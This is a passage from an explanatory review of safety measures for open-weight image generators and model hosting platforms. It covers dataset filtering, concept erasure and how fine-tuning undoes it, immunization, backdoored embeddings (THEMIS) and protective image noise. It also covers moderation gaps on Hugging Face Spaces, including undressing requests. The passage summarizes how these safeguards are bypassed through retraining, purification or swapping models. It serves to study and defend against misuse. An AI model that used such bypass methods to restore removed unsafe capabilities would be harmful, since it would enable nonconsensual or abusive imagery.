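Filtering out pictures of children also removes much of what appears with them. On LAION-Face, raters' confidence that a picture made from the prompt "playground" showed a playground fell by 2.3 points on the seven-point scale after filtering. Every picture in that collection contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures are mostly children's, so the filter probably removed most of the playgrounds. On CC3M, where 58% of pictures contain no people, the change was not significant.

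In response to "mother", both filtered models also drew women who were older, by about 12 years on CC3M and 9 years on LAION-Face. On LAION-Face, pictures of women more often looked like paintings. A filter with fewer false alarms corrected the mothers' ages on LAION-Face, but on CC3M it made the model worse at drawing playgrounds.

The usual quality score, which compares large sets of generated and real pictures, barely reflected these changes. It differed significantly between filtered and unfiltered models in only two of eight comparisons, so a developer who relied on it might conclude that filtering had done almost no harm.

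### What a stand-in can establish

The figure of 12 pictures applies to children wearing glasses. The test pictures showed faces and clothed people, whereas abuse material may hide faces and depend on body poses. Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's abilities may differ between the two, which they could not legally test. Their models were also small and produced pictures of only 256 by 256 pixels. Even for a subject as simple as children wearing glasses, raters sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a child.

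The comparison between filtered and fine-tuned models is more informative than the count because it separates the difficulty that filtering added from the difficulty of drawing a child in glasses. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the added difficulty. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current child filtering gives open-weight models no protection. The evidence supports this well for users who retrain a model from which the developer filtered only children. The conclusion is too strong for users who only write prompts, because filtering affects the model's weights and so slows these users down wherever the model runs. The study also leaves open what would happen if a developer removed both children and sexual content, which would force a user to restore two concepts.

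### Unsafe pictures from clean data

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested filtering across a wider range of content, including violence, nudity and self-harm. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs. The team trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model separately on seven datasets that differed in size and in the share of unsafe pictures. They gave each resulting model 10,000 prompts, nine tenths of which were intended to elicit unsafe pictures.

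| Unsafe share of about 8 million training pictures | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

The proportion of unsafe training pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to 20.6% unsafe output when mixed into 8 million pictures and 26.2% when mixed into 1 million. Filtering made no measurable difference when prompts were harmless, as every model then produced about 1% unsafe output.

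The more surprising figure, 16.6%, probably comes partly from the text encoder, which other developers had trained separately on web-scale data. When Friedrich and colleagues switched to an encoder designed to suppress unsafe meanings, the figure fell to 9.6%. The rest may come from combining harmless concepts, or from unsafe pictures that the classifier missed, since "0%" means only that it flagged nothing.

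Next, the team fine-tuned all seven models on a small set of attractive pictures, none of which the classifier had flagged. Unsafe output rose in every model, by 4 to almost 10 percentage points. The model trained on fully filtered data went from 16.6% to 25.3%, about the same as a model trained on 5% unsafe pictures. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning made the models better at producing images in general, including those the unsafe prompts described. They think the same effect may partly explain why unsafe output has risen across successive open models since 2022.

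Friedrich and colleagues' claim that safety filtering is "effectively free" is compatible with the damage that Creţu and colleagues found in images of playgrounds and mothers. Friedrich and colleagues removed 1.2% of their pictures, while Creţu and colleagues removed about 27%. Friedrich and colleagues also measured quality with overall scores, which barely changed in the other study either.

### Erased concepts return after harmless training

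Filtering requires training a new model, so a developer with a finished one may prefer to erase the concept. *On the Limitations of Concept Unlearning as a Mitigation Strategy*, a 2026 Princeton undergraduate thesis, tested several erasure methods on two versions of Stable Diffusion. It reports that, even before any retraining, the methods removed "child", the subject Creţu and colleagues studied, much less effectively than ordinary objects, and did worse still with detailed prompts.

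Retraining weakens the erasure further, even when the user doesn't intend it to. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned edited copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on three sets of harmless pictures. The table gives the share of generated images with exposed body parts. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over the three sets. Many of the test prompts asked for nudity. Safe self-distillation, an erasure method, trains the model to treat the unwanted description like an empty prompt.

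| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 56.5% | 50.8% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, whole model edited | 11.5% | 27.4% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, edit stored as an adapter | 4.5% | 17.1% |
| Safe self-distillation, whole model edited | 4.3% | 24.8% |
| Safe self-distillation, edit stored as an adapter | 3.7% | 29.1% |

After fine-tuning, the edited models produced such images at a third to just over half the rate of the unedited model. Violence and Van Gogh's style, which had also been erased, partly came back too.

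A harmless example comes from FLUX.1, a more recent model. When prompts asked for a signature, it drew one in only 3% of pictures. After fine-tuning on pictures without signatures, it drew one in 25%. The developers have not said how they made signatures rare, so the fine-tuning may not have reversed a deliberate edit, but it clearly brought out an ability the model already had.

Kim and colleagues attribute the effect to where erasure leaves the model's parameters. Long training had brought the original model to a point where its errors on pictures in general were small, and erasure moves the parameters away from that point. New training reduces the errors again, and the quickest way to do so is partly to move back. In their experiments, unsafe output rose early, before the model had picked up the style of the new pictures. Subtracting the fine-tuning adapter from the original model also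 made that model generate less nudity, which suggests that the adapter had learned to cancel the erasure.

Their remedy is to keep the two changes apart. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a new adapter $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}$ while the safety adapter $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ is attached to the original weights $W_0$:

$$W' = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W_{\text{ft}}$$

Kim and colleagues detach the safety adapter, train a different adapter $\Delta W^{*}_{\text{ft}}$ on the original weights, and put the safety adapter back afterward:

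$$W^{*} = W_0 + \Delta W_{\text{safe}} + \Delta W^{*}_{\text{ft}}$$

The new adapter then has no erasure to cancel. After fine-tuning this way, 6.1% of images showed exposed body parts with Erased Stable Diffusion and 1.8% with safe self-distillation, compared with 17.1% and 29.1% when the safety adapter stayed attached.

The remedy suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, since the company can put the safety adapter back itself. In an open release, however, the publisher would have to distribute the unedited weights with the safety adapter as a separate file, and users could leave the adapter out as easily as a bundled filter. Kim and colleagues describe the remedy as an intermediate solution.

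### Training a model to be hard to retrain

Other researchers try to make the released weights themselves resist training. One approach, called immunization, began with *IMMA* (2023). Let $\theta$ be the released weights, $\phi$ the parameters that a user trains, and $c'$ the concept to protect. The developer solves two nested problems:

$$\max_{\theta}\; L(c';\, \theta, \phi^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi}\; L(c';\, \theta, \phi)$$

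The inner problem simulates a user who trains the model on the concept as well as possible. The outer problem is to find weights that keep the error large even after this training. The resulting model should be a poor starting point for learning the concept.

*IMMA* protected one concept at a time. *Multi-concept Model Immunization through Differentiable Model Merging* (2024) combines weights immunized against different concepts, and it outperformed two extensions of *IMMA*. *GIFT* (2025) argues that earlier defences either damage the model or fail when a determined user fine-tunes it. It adds training to preserve safe concepts and reports better resistance than *IMMA* on objects, styles and sexual content.

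Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, combine erasure with a penalty for anyone who tries to undo it. They reason that a model relearns quickly partly because it still knows related harmless concepts, as "skin" is related to "nudity". Their method simulates a user's training on the erased concept and then adjusts the released weights so that this training goes badly. Let $L_F$ be the model's error on the erased concept, $L_R$ its error on the concepts it should keep, $\tau$ the size of the user's training step and $\zeta$ a weight. For one small step, the quantity that the developer minimizes is approximately

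$$-L_F + \tau\,\lVert \nabla L_F \rVert^2 + \tau\zeta\,\nabla L_F \cdot \nabla L_R$$

Minimizing the first term keeps the model bad at the erased concept. The squared term makes the slope of $L_F$ as small as possible, so each of the user's training steps achieves little. The last term pushes the two slopes in opposite directions, so whatever improves the erased concept damages the related concepts the model was supposed to keep. Gao and colleagues call this self-destruction.

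The formula is an approximation around the weights at release. Training moves the weights away from that point, and the error grows with the square of the distance, so the formula offers little assurance about long training. The paper's stated aim is to slow relearning. Its SDXL examples, which use cartoon characters such as Snoopy, compare ordinary and meta-unlearned models after 100 training steps on the erased concept.

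*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, November 2026) reports that fine-tuning changes some attention heads, the small units that work in parallel inside an attention layer, much less than others. After someone fine-tunes an erased model, these stable heads are also the closest to their state in the original model. Li and colleagues conclude that an edit should leave these heads unchanged.

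Their method, SHACE, first fine-tunes the original model in several ways on subjects unrelated to the erased concept. For each head, it finds the main directions of the head's output before and after, as the columns of two matrices $U_0$ and $U$ with $r$ columns each, and computes

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\lVert U_0^\top U \rVert_F^2}{r}$$

which is 1 if the directions span the same space and 0 if they have nothing in common. The final score also takes into account how much the strength of the output changed. SHACE then freezes the 30 highest-scoring heads and erases the concept by changing other parameters.

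The table shows results for erasing guns. The basic test measures how often guns still appear, and the attack test uses prompts optimized to bring them back. "After" is the worst result from three kinds of fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated pictures. ResAlign, a 2025 method, simulates fine-tuning under many configurations during erasure.

| Method | Basic test, before | After | Attack test, before | After |
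|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | 2% | 24% | 20% | 60% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 8% | 14% | 36% | 56% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 22% |

SHACE also resisted two kinds of fine-tuning that were not used to choose the heads. After either kind, guns appeared in 4% of cases, compared with 12% and 14% for ResAlign. The erasure still held when Li and colleagues increased training from 200 to 600 steps.

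However, the paper's comparisons cast some doubt on its explanation. With no heads frozen, the basic rate rose from 0% to 34% after fine-tuning, so freezing clearly helps. But freezing 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable ones, kept the rate at 4%, slightly better than the 6% for the chosen heads. The choice of heads mattered mainly in the attack test, where freezing the random or least stable heads gave much worse results even before fine-tuning. Restricting where the edit can go may therefore matter more for persistence than finding the stable heads.

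A larger limitation is that all this fine-tuning used unrelated pictures. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no edit of this kind, including SHACE, has a general guarantee against a user who trains directly on the erased concept.

### How the tests compare with training from scratch

Creţu and colleagues' standard for an open model is that restoring a removed concept should take about as much effort as training from scratch. Training their own small models took five days on four graphics processors, or 480 GPU-hours, but 16 minutes of fine-tuning undid the filter. Even for models this small, a defence would have to make that fine-tuning take about 1,800 times longer to meet the standard.

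The published tests are much shorter than Creţu and colleagues' fine-tuning, which ran for about eight times as many steps as the longest test of SHACE and 50 times as many as Gao and colleagues' examples. At a similar speed, 600 steps would take about two minutes. A concept that stays removed through two minutes of training on unrelated pictures may well return after an hour of training meant to restore it. A stronger test would train on the erased concept itself until it returned, and compare the time this took with the time needed to teach the concept to a model that had never seen it.

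That comparison would also show when further work on a defence stops being useful. Once restoring an erased concept takes as long as teaching it to a perfectly filtered model, erasure has done all that filtering could do. In the Sprigatito test, even that level of protection was not enough. Immunization tries to go further than filtering by making a model learn one subject more slowly than any other new one.

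### Whether a modest delay is worth having

Defenders of these methods can reply that a barrier doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful. This argument is most convincing for people who aren't trying to get around the barrier. Someone who fine-tunes a model on pictures of a dog and then shares it may not know that the training has weakened the erasure of a concept. SHACE could help this person and everyone who uses the resulting model.

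It is harder to judge how well these defences deter casual misuse. Someone who wants a fake photograph of a landmark on fire may give up if they have to learn to train a model. But the one-click services that Creţu and colleagues describe remove most of that effort, and a defence that lengthens the computing from 16 minutes to an hour changes little for someone who only has to press a button and wait. There is no good estimate of how many users a delay would discourage, because the experiments so far measure how models respond to training and use people only to rate pictures.

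Creţu and colleagues doubt that small barriers would deter people seeking child sexual abuse material, who can share the effort. A defence that made retraining a hundred times slower would lengthen it from 16 minutes to about 27 hours on one rented processor, but only one person would have to do it, and others could then use copies of the retrained model without the delay.

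## Restrictions built into a shared embedding

A publisher's edits to a base model stop working when the user retrains that model or runs another one. Wu and colleagues' method, THEMIS, instead puts the restriction in an add-on, a Textual Inversion embedding. It trains the embedding so that certain words used with it produce an unrelated picture. With a censored embedding of the Eiffel Tower, a user can still get a painting of the tower, but a request for the tower on fire produces a red teapot.

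The method requires control only at the time of release, and it ties the restriction to something the user wants. Unlike a filter, the embedding cannot be deleted without losing the subject too. How much the restriction achieves therefore depends on whether the user can get the same subject another way.

### How a single vector learns a subject

Textual Inversion comes from Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*. Their method learns a subject from three to five pictures. The new word's vector $v$ starts as a copy of the vector for a rough description, such as "sculpture". Each training step computes $\ell(v)$, the squared error in the model's noise estimate for one of the pictures, with a caption such as "a photo of $S^*$". The gradient, which gives the direction in which this error rises fastest, follows from the chain rule:

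$$\nabla_v \ell = 2\left(\frac{\partial \epsilon_\theta}{\partial c}\,\frac{\partial c}{\partial v}\right)^{\!\top}\big(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c(v)) - \epsilon\big)$$

The two derivatives describe how a small change in $v$ alters the encoded caption, and how a change in the encoded caption alters the noise estimate. Training then moves $v$ slightly against the gradient. Gal and colleagues ran 5,000 such steps in about two hours on two data-centre processors.

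They found a trade-off between likeness and "editability", meaning how well other words in the prompt can change the subject. Vectors close to those of real words combined well with other words but missed details of the subject, while vectors farther away captured the subject better but reduced the effect of the rest of the prompt.

A creator could block images of the tower on fire with an embedding that overrides every other word in the prompt, but this would also block paintings of the tower. THEMIS has to block some edits and allow others. A single vector can do this because the text encoder recomputes each word in the context of its neighbours. The encoded caption for "$S^*$ on fire" differs throughout from the one for "a painting of $S^*$", so the creator can use training to search for a $v$ that produces a teapot for the first caption and the tower for the second.

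### The two-term loss

Security researchers call a hidden response to a chosen trigger a backdoor, and it is normally something an attacker plants. Wu and colleagues use backdoors as a defence. The creator supplies photographs of the subject, a list of censored words $w_1, \dots, w_N$, and unrelated target pictures for those words. Training then looks for

$$v^* = \arg\min_v\; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(v)) \rVert^2\right] + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t^{(i)}, t, c(v, w_i)) \rVert^2\right]$$

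Here $z_t$ is a noisy photograph of the tower, $z_t^{(i)}$ is a noisy target picture for the censored word $w_i$, and $c(v, w_i)$ is the encoded caption containing both the new word and the censored word. The first term is the ordinary Textual Inversion loss. The second term decreases as captions containing a censored word come closer to producing their target pictures, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

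The sum makes training slow, because every word on the list needs its own pass through the model. A list of ten words takes about 5.5 times as long as ordinary training. To save time, Wu and colleagues choose each training example at random. With probability $\beta$, it is a photograph of the tower with an ordinary caption. Otherwise, it is a target picture whose caption contains one word drawn from the list. Writing $L_0$ for the error on the tower and $L_i$ for the error on word $i$, the average loss per example is

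$$\beta L_0 + \frac{1-\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i$$

Dividing by $\beta$ gives the two-term loss again, with $\lambda = (1-\beta)/(\beta N)$. Wu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so a list of ten words has $\lambda = 0.1$. A training step takes the same time however long the list is, but each word gets a smaller share of the training as the list grows. The target pictures also come out worse, though their quality hardly matters. This shortcut worked better on Latent Diffusion, a forerunner of Stable Diffusion. For Stable Diffusion, the researchers preferred to keep both terms and use a random part of the list at each step.

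Censoring "on fire" does little if users can type "burning" instead. Wu and colleagues therefore group words whose vectors lie close together and give each group its own target. A creator might map "fire", "burning" and "fiery" to the teapot, and words for rebellion to a different object. When the researchers censored groups for burning, rebellion and ruin at once, the protection success rates were 96%, 94% and 100% respectively. Synonyms missing from the list often triggered the restriction too, and tended to do so more reliably the more closely they resembled a censored word.

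### What the tests found

Wu and colleagues tested the method on Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1, in four scenarios based on a content policy from OpenAI. They trained each embedding with five photographs of the subject and two pictures for each target. One hundred people aged 21 to 30 then judged whether pictures made from censored prompts matched those prompts. The questionnaire didn't mention protection and included harmless pictures to disguise its purpose. The table gives the protection success rates.

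| Scenario | Latent Diffusion, ordinary embedding | Latent Diffusion, THEMIS | Stable Diffusion 2.1, ordinary embedding | Stable Diffusion 2.1, THEMIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, such as a landmark on fire | 3% | 99% | 25% | 98% |
| Sexual material | 8% | 100% | 47% | 97% |
| Illegal activity | 23% | 100% | 33% | 95% |
| Shocking content | 2% | 100% | 14% | 100% |

Ordinary embeddings restrict nothing but still score as high as 47%, because the rate also counts pictures that miss the prompt by accident. The user's success rate is more informative. For deception on Stable Diffusion 2.1, it fell from 75% to 2% per picture. In the security game, this raises the number of pictures a user needs from 3 to 149, and the time from half a minute to 25 minutes.

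The perfect scores are also less certain than they look. If a score of 100% is based on about 100 pictures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%. Raters also disagreed about a fair number of the Stable Diffusion pictures.

The restriction did little harm to ordinary pictures. Wu and colleagues measured how closely pictures from uncensored prompts resembled the original photographs, using a CLIP score where 1 means identical. The score fell in six of eight comparisons, by at most 0.054, and rose slightly in the other two. Scores for how well pictures followed the rest of the prompt never fell by more than 0.01.

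Several attempts to defeat the restriction had little effect. Protection stayed between 89% and 95% when users misspelled the censored words, and above 90% when the researchers damaged or removed part of the embedding. It also held when they changed the base model, at 96% on a copy of Stable Diffusion 2 that they had fine-tuned on unsafe pictures and 98% on Openjourney, a popular customized model. Wu and colleagues attribute the 96% result to the text encoder, which the fine-tuning had left largely unchanged.

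Some attacks brought back the fire, but the tower was missing from the picture. Wu and colleagues count these attacks as failures, which is reasonable, since a picture of another building on fire is useless for a rumour about the Eiffel Tower. But no embedding can stop a user from altering a permitted picture of the tower with other software.

### Who can make their own embedding

All of these results rest on the assumption that users lack the pictures or skill to make the embedding themselves. Wu and colleagues' own work weakens both parts of this assumption. They collected the photographs of their subjects from the internet. According to the instructions published with their code, training starts with a single command and takes an estimated 20 to 50 minutes on two consumer graphics cards.

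The Eiffel Tower is a particularly weak case because Stable Diffusion can already draw it from its name alone. The Intempo building does require an embedding, but visitors' photographs are enough to make one. The same is true of most people with a public profile. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) says that a few public selfies are enough for a personalized model to show someone in a scene they were never in.

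The assumption holds better for things few people have seen, such as an heirloom in a private house or a product before its launch. The creator has all the pictures, so strangers depend on the file the creator chose to share.

But sharing the file weakens this advantage. An embedding worth downloading must produce good pictures of the object, and users will post some of them. Once enough are in circulation, someone else may be able to learn the object from them. Wu and colleagues found that further training an embedding on its own pictures made little difference to its restriction. They suggest that the pictures already matched what the embedding produced, so training had little to correct. That explanation doesn't apply to a new embedding trained on the pictures, which they didn't test. For a secret design, then, the restriction probably works best soon after release and weakens as pictures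 spread.

### Protective noise on photographs

Even public subjects would be safe from copycat embeddings if people could publish photographs that nobody else could train on. Several research groups have tried to achieve this by adding faint noise to a photograph $x$ before it goes online. If $\delta$ is the noise and $b$ is the largest change allowed to any colour value, the person publishing the photograph wants to solve

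$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le b}\; L(x;\,\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L(x+\delta;\,\theta)$$

As in immunization, the inner problem simulates a user's training and the outer problem is to make that training fail, but the defender changes the photograph instead of the model. An exact solution would take too long, so the published methods approximate it with a stand-in copy of the model the user is likely to train.

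Glaze, a tool for artists, misleads the model about an artwork's style. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how it works. Glaze picks a style that is neither too close to the artist's own nor too far from it, choosing from artists whose work is in the public domain. It makes a version of the artwork in that style, then changes the original slightly so that a neural network's internal description of it moves towards that of the restyled version while a person sees almost no difference.

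Wu and colleagues object that such noise is meant to prevent all personalization, when many creators want people to use their work properly. A creator could still combine the two methods by adding noise to every public photograph, so that nobody else can make a good embedding, and releasing a single censored embedding for permitted uses. This would work only if the noise remained effective after users altered the photographs.

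Most of the evidence is discouraging. *Fragile by Design* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods for stopping a model from learning a face and concluded that none still protected the person once someone had processed the photographs. The patterns that Glaze adds recur from picture to picture, which makes them easier to remove.

Newer papers report better results. The noise in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) withstood common image processing. The method in *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025), tested against Textual Inversion and DreamBooth, withstood moderate but not heavy cleaning by a diffusion model. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) proposes noise that targets the diffusion model used for cleaning.

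In November 2026, Park and colleagues compared nine earlier methods with their own, PDM, a small diffusion model that generates the noise for a photograph in about a second. The slowest earlier method takes 28 minutes. They trained personalized versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on four photographs per person and scored the results by multiplying the share of pictures with a detectable face by how closely those faces resembled the person. A lower score means better protection. The table gives averages for ten people and includes PhotoGuard, the best of the earlier methods on unprocessed photographs of faces.

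| Photographs used for training | No noise | PhotoGuard | PDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| After light processing, five kinds | 0.40–0.44 | 0.39–0.45 | 0.12–0.22 |
| Regenerated by an image model, two kinds | 0.39–0.41 | 0.41 | 0.37–0.41 |
| As published, but with SDXL as the base model | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.46 |

PhotoGuard's protection disappeared after light processing. PDM kept much of its protection, but it too failed after an image model regenerated the photographs. On SDXL, which dates from 2023, all five earlier methods the researchers tried did no better than leaving the photographs alone. PDM gave some protection there, but its score of 0.46 is higher than an unprotected person's on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The comparison leaves out the three newer methods from 2025, so it doesn't show how well they work.

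Results for other uses of a photograph are no better. *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) reports that noise from PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze sometimes made edited pictures follow the user's instructions more closely. *IPV-Bench* (2026) tests protection methods against models that turn a photograph into a video. No method worked reliably across the models, and random noise of the same strength did as well as specially designed noise.

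A person has to choose the protective noise before posting a photograph and can't improve it later, but someone who saves the photograph can wait for better cleaning tools or a new base model. Photographs already online have no noise, and friends may post others without adding it.

### Protection that needs the model's help

Some proposed defenses require the developers of base models to take part. *PersGuard* (2025) puts a backdoor in the base model so that attempts to personalize it to a protected subject fail. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (Kang, Park and Ahn, 2026) trains a model's autoencoder to turn photographs with protective noise into high-contrast patterns, which prevents users from editing them properly.

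In Kang and colleagues' tests, users could remove the ordinary version of this protection with one round of retraining. When the researchers first trained the model against simulated attacks, most of the protection remained after 20 rounds of retraining. Kang and colleagues describe this gain as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security". The extra training also about tripled the autoencoder's squared error in reproducing ordinary pictures, which affects everyone who uses the model, including people who never asked for protection.

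They also assume that the user can't get an unprotected copy of the modified component. If the restriction is in the base model, the user can bypass it by running a different model, which is the problem THEMIS was designed to avoid.

### What the creator must supply

THEMIS has limits even when nobody else can make the embedding. It works from a list of words, and a user may be able to produce a damaging picture without any of them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the method prevents every unsafe picture, and they leave the choice of words to the creator. They argue that very roundabout wording is less likely to produce the harmful picture, and their tests with synonyms partly support this.

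A list can also block too much. In one test, the word "fire" alone triggered a restriction meant for "on fire", with a success rate of 99.5%. This helps against careless evasion, but it might spoil an innocent picture of the tower behind a campfire. Wu and colleagues noticed this over-censorship but gave it less attention because they consider missed misuse more dangerous.

The embedding's size also limits the list. On Latent Diffusion, its 1,280 numbers have to encode the subject and all the targets. When Wu and colleagues censored several groups of words, some of the targets merged, producing an alarm clock in the shape of a red teapot. That is harmless, but ordinary pictures of the subject also got worse as the list grew. Using two or three vectors for the new word leaves more room but makes the file slightly larger.

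The creator also needs the original photographs, because the method trains the embedding from scratch. Someone who shared an embedding years ago can add a restriction only if they still have the photographs and are willing to retrain it. Finding good settings takes trial and error, especially with a long list.

The greatest obstacle may be persuading people to restrict the embeddings they share. An artist who shares an original character has a reason to protect it. A fan who shares an embedding of a celebrity has much less reason, since misuse harms the celebrity, while adding restrictions means extra work and slightly worse pictures for the fan. If several people have shared embeddings of the same celebrity, a user who wants to misuse one can choose an uncensored version.

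### Restricting adapters in the same way

Later work removes some of these obstacles for low-rank adapters. In *LoRAShield* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the sharing platform edits the adapter at the owner's request, without the original pictures. The edit takes about 14 seconds.

Let $W$ be a table of numbers in one of the base model's cross-attention layers, $\Delta W$ the adapter's correction to it, and $\alpha$ the strength at which the user applies the adapter. The platform looks for a new correction $\widehat{\Delta W}$ that solves

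$$\min_{\widehat{\Delta W}}\; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \tau}\; \big\lVert (W + \alpha\widehat{\Delta W} + \delta)\,c_{\text{bad}} - (W + \alpha\Delta W)\,c_{\text{safe}} \big\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \widehat{\Delta W} - \Delta W \rVert^2$$

The first part makes the unwanted concept, with text vector $c_{\text{bad}}$, produce what a safe concept would have produced. The small disturbance $\delta$ is the worst case within a limit $\tau$, so the edit also covers related wordings. The last part keeps the adapter close to the original. A language model widens the coverage by supplying synonyms for the unwanted concept and opposites to serve as safe replacements. The platform then compresses the result back into the adapter's usual two narrow tables.

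The base model can still draw the unwanted concept by itself, so the edited adapter has to counteract that ability. As with THEMIS, the user can't remove the restriction without losing the subject or style. Applying the adapter at a lower strength weakens both the restriction and the likeness.

Chen and colleagues tested the edit on adapters for a 3D style and a pixel-art style, with three base models. On prompts that asked for nudity, the edit lowered a nudity detector's score from 0.28–0.74 to 0.02–0.13. When they combined one edited adapter with each of five popular unedited ones, the score never rose above 0.08. The method also worked on Stable Diffusion 3, which has a newer design. The researchers did not test cases where users retrain the edited adapter or attach it to an incompatible base model, because they expected both to spoil the pictures.

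Like Wu and colleagues, they assume the user has neither the training pictures nor an unrestricted copy of the add-on. They acknowledge that someone with enough computing power could train a new adapter on pictures made with the shared one. They say they aim to make casual or large-scale misuse impractical, and they do not expect to stop a determined user.

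## What a hosting platform can enforce before download

A sharing platform that can edit adapters, as LoRAShield requires, can also take the simpler step of choosing which files to offer and to whom. Like the publisher, it loses control of each copy once somebody downloads it, but until then it can act on the files of thousands of publishers at once.

### Powers over supply

| Power | Whom it binds | Copies already taken |
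|---|---|---|
| Upload rules | People who publish on that site | Keep working |
| Review before publication | The same people | None yet, so review can stop the first one |
| Removal | Anyone who hasn't downloaded the file | Keep working |
| Age or identity checks | People who want an account or a restricted page | Keep working, and can pass to people nobody checked |
| Gated downloads | People who request the file | Keep working, but the publisher knows who took one |
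| Licence terms | People who accept them | Terms still apply, but someone has to discover a breach |
| Search ranking | People who browse the site | Keep working |

A file host has fewer chances to intervene than an image service because a user can download a model once and then make any number of pictures unobserved.

Uploaders can also choose the host whose rules suit them. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) compared the published rules of seven hosts, including Hugging Face and Civitai. All seven prohibited or restricted models that imitate real people, but only three restricted sexualized poses. An eighth site, which archives models from elsewhere, published no content rules.

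Review before publication is the surest way to keep a harmful file from spreading, but hosts seem to make little use of it. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluation without Generation* that Civitai still relies on its users and outsiders to report harmful models. Hugging Face also responds to complaints, though unevenly. In July 2025, Transformer sent the company links to models designed for sexual images of real people, and it removed some but not all (*Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*). In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found much the same with models for cyberattacks, which became a bigger issue after Nvidia bought the company.

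Age checks can keep children away from adult models, but they don't stop adults from misusing those models. Identity checks make it harder for a banned uploader to come back under a new name.

On Hugging Face, the publisher decides whether to gate a model and can approve requests automatically or one at a time. Hugging Face supplies the access request form and requires an account. A gate like the one on FLUX.2 [dev] probably deters some people who don't want to be on a list of downloaders, but any approved user can repost the file.

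Licence terms are meant to apply to every copy of a model. A publisher can rarely detect a breach on a home computer, but it can easily find a public repost and ask the host to take it down. Licences are therefore easier to enforce against people who redistribute a model than against people who use it privately.

### Tools that ran on Hugging Face's servers

Besides files, Hugging Face hosts "Spaces", web programs mostly by outside developers that let visitors run a model in a browser. The prompts and pictures pass through the Space, so its developer can check them, and Hugging Face can take the Space offline. Together, the developer and Hugging Face have the run-time control that a publisher of open weights lacks.

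In *Unmoderated by Design*, a July report for the European non-profit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined whether anyone was using this control. On June 25, they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 kinds of generative task. They then used a language model to analyze the source code of those that produce pictures or video. Of these, only 3% checked the finished picture, typically with Stable Diffusion's old safety filter, and none checked the prompt or the picture a user had uploaded.

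The researchers also tested the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and openly asked it to undress the person. Seven of the nine complied. ChatGPT and Gemini refuse such requests, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

Finally, they put up their own image-editing Spaces for a week. These logged each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 different requests, 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture, and about 50 (6.7%) targeted a minor. Celebrities and other recognizable people accounted for only 3.6% of requests.

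The code review and model tests are good evidence that popular Spaces lacked basic safeguards. The usage figures are less certain. Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised their Spaces as adult tools. But they logged nothing about the users, to protect privacy, so a few people could have sent many of the requests, rewording them after each error. It is also unclear how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people.

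Hugging Face's policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent. The company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan cited both statements and asked the company what the technical limits were. WIRED reported that Hugging Face did not answer many of its questions about moderation. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission and two national authorities, according to Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026).

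The company's objection has some force, because Spaces can contain almost any code and a single filter may not fit them all. Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) replied in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that a host can test Spaces from outside. Of 55 trending image-editing Spaces, 83% used Gradio, a toolkit that lets other programs send requests automatically. They propose checking whether an edited picture is sexual and still shows the same face as the original. Their automated system for finding Spaces that could undress people in pictures found several in August 2026.

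These tests come without error rates, and testing a Space is different from filtering every request to it. But Hugging Face could use such tests to find and disable the worst Spaces without building a universal filter.

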